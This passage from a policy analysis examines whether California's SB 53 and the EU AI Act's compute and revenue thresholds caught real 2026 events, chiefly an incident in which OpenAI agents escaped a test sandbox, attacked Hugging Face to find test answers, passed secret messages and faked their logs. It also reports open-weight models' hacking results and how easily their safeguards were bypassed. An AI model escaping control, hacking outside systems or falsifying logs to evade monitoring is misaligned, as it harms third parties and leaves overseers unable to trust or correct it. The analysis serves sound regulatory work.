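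Leaving out the safeguards may have done no direct damage, because GPT-5.3-Codex is not known to have attacked anyone on its own. The greater harm could be that OpenAI was less prepared for what followed. OpenAI said in February that it was speeding up work on internal monitoring, but it did not announce the stricter controls until August, after the Hugging Face attack. If it had required those controls before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely among its own staff, it would have needed them five months before its models escaped.

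## What does the 2026 Hugging Face incident show about California's thresholds?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's servers without anyone telling them to. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but the state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. The case is a good test of whether a rule can miss a serious event even when nobody is trying to avoid the rule.

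### The attack and the state's answer

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models got out of an isolated test network and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

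About 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own) found a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced its part on July 21.

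SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

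### Which condition excluded it?

A developer must report an incident only if it involves a model above the compute threshold and fits one of four definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Type of incident | Further conditions | Did the hack fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them | Death or bodily injury results | No |
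| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | No, because there was no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

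The third definition comes closest to describing the hack, which fell outside it only because there was no known injury. The guide *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the injury condition to late amendments.

The fourth definition doesn't require harm. METR, an AI research nonprofit that investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission, found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear case of deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

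The law's exclusion for safety evaluations is narrower than KQED reported. KQED said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion appears in only one of the four definitions and covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. For example, if researchers tempt a model to trick its monitors to see whether it will, the result is not reportable. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and nobody had asked the models to fake their logs.

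OpenAI could reply that a hacking test without filters encourages models to get around controls of every kind. It would have a better argument under the last condition, that the deception must show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, because the models were looking for test answers and their target stopped them. But the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and these models did both. The state could reasonably have decided either way if the models were above the compute threshold.

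No published figure shows whether they were. OpenAI has designated a safety framework under SB 53, which suggests that it regards itself as a frontier developer. But the duty to report depends on the model involved in the incident as well as the company. If a frontier developer has an incident with a smaller model, reporting it is "encouraged, but not required" under the statute.

McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, says California's own review concluded that the incident was unreportable because the law relies on the compute threshold. That explanation and the press's can both be right, since failing either test makes an incident unreportable. But the injury condition is the better-supported reason here. It rules out the most obvious definition regardless of model size, and the emergency office's public explanation concerned which incidents the law covers, not training compute.

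The difference matters for fixing the law. The table shows whether OpenAI would have had to report the hack under different versions of SB 53.

| Change to the law | If the models were above 10^26 | If they were between 10^25 and 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only under the deception definition | No |
| Lower the compute threshold to 10^25 | Only under the deception definition | Only under the deception definition |
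| Count any loss of control, even without injury | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the compute threshold, which Anthropic has proposed for federal law, would not have been enough to make the hack clearly reportable.

### Did any company meet the thresholds when the law passed?

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when it passed. If she meant the compute threshold, her claim conflicts with the available estimates. Seven months before the governor signed the law, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates is well above that threshold. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, already exceeded it.

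Brookings also said that no existing model met the threshold, which it described as several orders of magnitude above the current generation. The gap can't have been that large, since even GPT-4, from 2023, was within a factor of five of the threshold.

Bauer-Kahan may instead have meant that no company had yet had an incident serious enough to report, which is more plausible. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Compliance is hard to check because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the emergency office does not have to publish even an anonymized summary until January 1, 2027.

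### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, because the bill included several ways for the state to act.

He is probably right about the type of incident. The California Legislature's summary of SB 1047 describes a duty to report "each artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model to the Attorney General, which sounds much broader than SB 53's four definitions. But thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the bill also started with a compute threshold of 10^26. If OpenAI's models were below that threshold, the vetoed bill might not have covered them either.

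SB 1047 might have helped more by requiring the outside audits that SB 53 left out. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who also criticized OpenAI in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, argues that mandatory audits could have pushed companies to prevent such losses of control. An auditor might have noticed weak test environments before July, whereas an incident report would have reached the state only after the incident.

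Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, an approach he said "could give the public a false sense of security". The law he signed a year later kept the 10^26 threshold and covered fewer kinds of incident.

### What California proposes to change

Newsom's office defended SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as a critical safety incident.

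The governor ordered a separate review on September 18. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors working inside AI companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

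The results came out on November 18. The state's Government Operations Agency had prepared them with the emergency office and four outside experts, among them Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- baseline safety standards, set by the state, for all AI companies
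- independent testing during training and development as well as at release
- wider reporting of safety incidents
- plans for shutting models down, with state power to order a shutdown in an emergency
- power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI

This list does not mention training compute. Wider incident reporting would address the injury condition, and standards for all companies would presumably apply to models below the 10^26 threshold, so the proposals are compatible with both explanations of why SB 53 missed the hack. Their effect would depend on details such as whether incident reporting would also cover smaller models.

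Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the attack.

### The state sued under older laws

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack and other incidents. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed OpenAI for running dangerous models in a flawed test environment (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

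The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance because its conduct could endanger infrastructure and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither claim depends on how much compute OpenAI used to train its models, so a company can fall outside every frontier AI threshold and still face a lawsuit over what its models do.

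Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $200,000. The other remedies are a greater threat to OpenAI, because Bonta wants a court to order it to change its business practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

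A lawsuit is a slow way to find out what happened, though. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September, and according to the complaint, OpenAI responded with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent. It published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. It also accuses the state of singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

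### Was anyone avoiding the law?

There is no sign that OpenAI designed the test or chose the size of its models to stay outside SB 53. It had a technical reason to switch off the filters, since it wanted to know what its models could do without them. It also announced the hack, though only after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. By September, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. Because the incidents involved three competing companies, the most likely reason they all fell outside the law is how legislators wrote it, which makes the non-coverage incidental.

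OpenAI did restrict what outsiders could learn. It let METR and its partner, Redwood Research, examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. These limits did not move the incident below a threshold, though they may have protected OpenAI from embarrassment or lawsuits.

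A report to the state would have added little in July. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, and OpenAI's public account already contained more than that. Reports of earlier incidents could have been more useful. Reuters found that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. If the law had covered any loss of control, and OpenAI had discovered this one by the end of May, the state would have known about it by mid-June. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to stop a company's tests, but officials could have started asking questions weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

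The emergency office is right that a state cannot usefully review every security problem at an AI company. But 80 reports from one of the largest developers would hardly overwhelm it, and SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for future policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

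The case could still encourage companies to avoid the law in future. If officials treat everything that happens during an evaluation as exempt, a company could escape the deception definition by describing more of its internal work as evaluation. This would take almost no effort and would not weaken its models. The state could prevent this by applying the exclusion as written, which would require a company to show that it designed the test to elicit deception.

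## Can smaller developers build dangerous models below the lines?

Mid-tier developers train their own general models with much less money or compute than companies such as OpenAI, so they are more likely to fall outside the thresholds altogether. Chinese mid-tier developers have built models that can carry out complex cyberattacks in tests. They almost certainly trained these models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and in some cases probably with fewer than 10^25. But a shortage of chips explains the size of their training runs better than the law does.

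### How much compute did these models take?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025):

6 x 37 billion x 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took an estimated 3.3 x 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and about 3% of California's. DeepSeek's chip records support this estimate. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 180,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip time for each trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million hours for the whole dataset. To perform that many operations in that time, each chip would have to run at about a third of its full speed, which is plausible for a large training run.

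The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 x 10^24 training operations. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives similar estimates for two other open-weight models, about 4 x 10^24 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 x 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

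These small runs produced strong models. DeepSeek-V3's base model used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, and beat it on most benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that a reasoning version of Kimi K2 was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, although it trailed the leading American models.

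The strongest Chinese models of 2026 are larger. GLM-5, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in February, has 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active (TechBriefly, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Import AI newsletter, 2026), of which about 86 billion would be active if the share is the same as in Kimi K2. The table shows how much training data would bring each model to the thresholds.

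| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 417 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 86 billion, if the share is the same as in K2 | 19 trillion | 194 trillion |

For comparison, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of suitable text is around 300 trillion tokens. GLM-5 is therefore probably below the European threshold, while Kimi K3 could easily be above it. Both are almost certainly below California's threshold, unless their developers used an extraordinary amount of compute after the first stage of training.

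### How far behind the frontier are they?

Evaluators usually measure the gap by finding when a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer, first performed as well as a newer open-weight model. Their results depend on which tests they use.

CAISI (2026) uses a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then finds the ability of each model (θ) and the difficulty of each task (δ) that best fit the results:

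chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI used the same approach in its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a newer model.

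Two other groups looked only at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, used Epoch's own index of hacking ability. The most recent comparison, AI researcher Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general score that allows comparisons over several years.

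| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
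| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days |

The 93-day figure is the newest, but it may be too low. Models often do better on well-known public tests than on private ones. V4 Pro appeared two months behind American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's. On a public test of fixing software bugs, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Import AI also reported some brittleness in Kimi K3, despite its exceptional benchmark results.

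It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so by its tests they have gained ground. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests the general gap may be widening. These comparisons also leave out any stronger models the leading companies have not released.

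### When will today's frontier fit below 10^25?

Mid-tier developers are using more compute each year and can learn from the leaders' models, so a lag of a few months doesn't mean that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in that time. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

The effect of better training methods alone is slower. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. It adds that more recent data point to a much faster fall. The nine-month doubling time mentioned earlier is equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year. If today's best models took C operations to train, the wait until the same ability needs only 10^25 is:

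years = ln(C / 10^25) / ln(yearly reduction)

The training compute of the best current models is uncertain, so the table uses two starting points. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run, took about 5 x 10^26. The tenfold rate illustrates much faster progress and is not a published estimate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Starting from 10^26 | Starting from 5 x 10^26 |
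|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | June 2029 | March 2031 |
| 3-fold | January 2029 | July 2030 |
| 10-fold | December 2027 | August 2028 |

DeepSeek-V3 needed about a twelfth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. Much of that saving came from switching to a mixture-of-experts design, which a developer can do only once, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the fastest rate than it might seem.

If open-weight models stay three to eight months behind closed ones, they will match today's best closed models by about the middle of 2027, well before most of the dates in the table. Many of them will therefore have taken more than 10^25 operations to train, and the European rules would cover them. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, even a model as capable as one that took 5 x 10^26 operations could be trained below California's threshold of 10^26 by about May 2028.

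### What can the models already do?

The best evidence of danger is in hacking. On UK AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from four months earlier that OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI could monitor its users and check their identities, but Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.2, so it couldn't do either for people who run their own copies.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot published its parameters, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Another simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around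 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker wants | No figure given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. Only three months earlier, Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it. The network is easier to attack than a real one, because it has no active defenders and the designers planted a route through it. Frontier models have also improved since then. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that, in every completed run, two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected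 network with no planted route.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, improved sharply without a new base model. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws, and it attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stages that follow the first large training run. Caputo warned in January 2025 that gains from outside the first run would weaken compute thresholds and let many more companies build frontier models. The state laws do count post-training, but if GLM-5.3 is still about the size of GLM-5, its post-training would have to use many times the compute of a normal first run to bring the total to 10^26.

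The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Epoch AI's experiment was closer to a real attack. Mozilla publishes the code for fixes to its Firefox browser before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this on its own for six recent versions of Firefox. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute. A victim would only have to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

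Low running costs make these models more useful to attackers. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro performed worse than GLM-5.2 in these simulations, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

The models' safeguards do little to prevent misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building an exploit with no stated malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the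 time but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can also remove its refusals altogether.

There is less evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models and in more detail. But the test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it shows weak safeguards rather than an ability to help build a weapon. SaferAI, a nonprofit, did test ability and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model refused none of the risky tasks in either field.

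Duties that apply before release matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's tests suggest that this was not enough. A mandatory outside check of the safeguards might have shown that before release, but SB 53 does not require one, so a lower threshold in California would not have added it.

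### Did anyone stay below a compute line on purpose?

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each took about a third of the 9 x 10^24 operations a developer could use while staying below the European threshold.

Limited chips better explain why DeepSeek stayed below the threshold. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, the version Nvidia made for China, and the main run took about 54 days. Reaching 10^25 operations would have taken the same chips five and a half months. The shortage extends across China. About 72% of the AI computing capacity installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If companies in both countries mostly use chips at home, all of China's developers together have about a seventh as much computing capacity as American developers.

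Money is a less convincing explanation. V3's training cost about $5.5 million in chip time, not counting research and salaries. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million and a run of 10^26 about $167 million. The larger sum is more than Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million, but investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, so it could probably raise the money. It would still need to get enough chips. Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on processors from the Chinese company Huawei.

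The closest case to a run sized to the threshold is Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which came out in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force. Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens:

6 x 72 billion x 18 trillion ≈ 7.8 x 10^24 FLOP

This is 22% below the European threshold, but Alibaba's previous large model also had 72 billion parameters, and the company also trained the smaller models in the same family on the new dataset. The largest open-weight Qwen3 model, released the following April, used about 4.8 x 10^24 operations because it had only 22 billion active parameters. If the law had been limiting how much compute Alibaba used, we would expect its next model to stay close to the threshold, not drop to half of it.

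By contrast, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released almost a year after the European duties began, has nearly three times as many parameters as Kimi K2. Whether or not K3 passed 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot seems to use more compute as it gets more chips.

The French company Mistral is a useful test of whether developers limit training to stay below the threshold, because it has better access to chips than its Chinese rivals and cannot easily avoid European law. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, took about 2 x 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold. Mistral evidently did not keep its training below the threshold, and neither did the developers on Epoch's list whose models were only just above it.

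Some developers may not have thought they needed to stay below the threshold. A Chinese company with no staff or assets in California could doubt that the state would ever collect a penalty, and ignoring a legal duty is easier than shrinking a model. Moving the threshold would not solve this enforcement problem.

One company has openly limited what its model can do. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before then, though it may have expected the controls. Even so, the company gave up the dangerous ability itself, which is what a safety rule would be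 meant to achieve. Because of this decision, K3.1 Pro's lag in hacking is probably longer than its 93-day lag in general ability.

Z.ai's behaviour is even harder to explain as avoidance. It advertised GLM-5.3's hacking ability and delayed the release because of it. A company hoping regulators would overlook a model below the compute threshold would have kept quiet about what the model could do, especially since the European Commission can still designate such a model.

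### Does the revenue line affect anyone yet?

Z.ai's revenue is still below California's $500 million threshold. According to CAISI, it has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, it will be about $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. SB 53 counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so Z.ai would cross the threshold in 2029. The law's fuller duties would then apply only if Z.ai had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

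Z.ai would have little reason to slow its growth to keep its revenue below $500 million. Its July valuation was about 620 times its 2025 revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect revenue to grow a great deal. If slower growth reduced that valuation by just 1%, shareholders would lose $650 million, while the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Alibaba earns far more than SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, so only the compute threshold could keep it outside the law's fuller duties. DeepSeek's founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and runs DeepSeek as a separate company. He probably did not separate them to avoid the revenue threshold, because he set up DeepSeek in 2023, two years before California adopted it. The law also counts the revenue of companies under common control, so the separation would not exclude High-Flyer's revenue.

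None of these cases documents a smaller developer deliberately avoiding a compute or revenue threshold. This doesn't prove that it has never happened, because a company could do so without leaving a public trace. The developers to watch are those whose next training run would exceed 10^25 FLOP by less than about 50%, the range in which avoidance was worthwhile in the earlier calculation. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 used too little compute for this choice to arise, but their successors may use enough.

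## Do builders of derivative models use the gaps?

Builders of derivative models modify, imitate or combine models that someone else has already trained. Many use techniques that improve a model while adding little to its counted training compute, sometimes on a very large scale. But there is no public evidence that any of them chose a technique because of a legal threshold, and the savings in chips and time are usually enough to explain the choice.

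*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways around the thresholds. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further. In model reuse, which includes distillation, a new model learns from an older one. Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model, so the larger model doesn't have to be trained from scratch. Heavy use of inference compute lets an unchanged model work longer on each answer.

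| Route | Estimated effect | Does the EU count it? | Does California's SB 53 count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15% more compute gives a detectable improvement | Yes | Yes, at least when the original developer does it |
| Distillation and other reuse | Up to 10 times less training compute | The new model's training, but not the older model's | The new model's training; the law does not mention the older model's |
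| Model expansion | 20–76% less training compute | Yes, including the smaller model's training | Probably, as a modification of an earlier model |
| Heavy inference | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | No | No |

### Fine-tuning and Europe's one-third rule

Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer could train a model to just below a threshold, then fine-tune it in a separate step that also stayed below it. That does not work in Europe if one company does both, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does after the first large training run as part of the same model, and add up the compute.

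The rule is different when another company does the fine-tuning. According to the full text of the guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) published, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model significantly. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 x 10^24 operations, the line is:

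3.3 x 10^24 / 3 = 1.1 x 10^24 FLOP

At DeepSeek's own cost per operation, that is about $1.8 million of chip time.

Crossing this line has modest consequences when the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. The modifier must document its changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. If the original model is in the systemic-risk category, the modified one is too, and the modifier must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Llama 3.1 405B is in that category, and a modification would cross the line at about 1.3 x 10^25 operations, or roughly $25 million of compute at the price used earlier.

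A modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is 3.3 x 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 x 10^22 for any other. If DeepSeek had kept V3's size and training data secret, the threshold for modifying it could therefore have been about 33 times lower.

The guidelines also measure compute in two ways. For an ordinary model, they count only operations that contribute directly to updating its parameters. For a systemic-risk model, or to check whether a model has become one, they count nearly everything that improved it, including the generation of private training data. The difference matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the results. Suppose a builder uses 4 x 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-V3, three quarters of them to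 generate attempts. If the narrow measure leaves those out, the modification counts as 1 x 10^24, just below the one-third line.

When a developer starts from existing parameters, the guidelines count the compute that went into them toward the 10^25 threshold, so a builder cannot reset the count by starting from another company's model. But the rules leave a gap. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took about 7.8 x 10^24 operations. If another company added 2.5 x 10^24, the total would be 1.03 x 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. The second company would not be a provider under the indicative test, because its modification would use only 32% of the original compute, and Alibaba would not have to count someone else's training. This can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 x 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, or designate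 the model.

Estimates can also fall on the wrong side of the threshold by accident. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so a builder could honestly report a modification of 31% when the true figure was 40%.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a stricter line of 15%, for use in the United States. They looked for the smallest increase in compute that would reliably improve a model, which they took to be a 2% fall in its prediction error:

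0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

An increase of 14.4% is enough to produce the smallest detectable improvement, and they rounded that figure up. On the same curve, which is steeper than the 2020 curve used earlier, an increase of one third cuts the error by about 4%. Europe's one-third threshold therefore allows improvements about twice as large as the smallest detectable one.

California's law has no one-third rule. It counts fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but its definition of a frontier developer seems to require the company itself to have used, or plan to use, that much compute. If so, a builder that added 5 x 10^25 operations to another company's model of 6 x 10^25 would have a model above the threshold without being a frontier developer. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered anyone who used at least 3 x 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a model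 that was already covered.

### How many builders come near a third?

Very few builders of derivative models use the gaps. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original model's training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% is 3.3 x 10^22 operations, about 3% of what the rule requires. The Commission acknowledged in the guidelines that few modifications might meet the rule's threshold in 2025, and described the rule as one for the future. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". It adds that the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

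DeepSeek-R1 shows how much training a leading developer added to turn an ordinary model, V3, into a strong reasoning model. MIRI estimates that R1 took about 4 x 10^24 operations in total. Subtracting V3's 3.3 x 10^24 leaves 0.7 x 10^24, or about 21% of V3's total, which is below the one-third threshold. That figure is uncertain because it is a small difference between two rough numbers. If R1's true total were 4.5 x 10^24, the addition would be 36%, just over the threshold. The one-third rule does not apply to R1, because DeepSeek modified its own model, but an outside company that did the same work would probably have had no new duties.

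At least one commercial builder seems to have gone far beyond a third. Cursor, an American company that sells AI coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. In March 2026, Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base. Cursor's own training would then be three times the original, or nine times the one-third line. Kimi K2.5 is itself an extension of Kimi K2, which took 3.0 x 10^24 operations, so the total would be at least:

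4 x 3.0 x 10^24 = 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP

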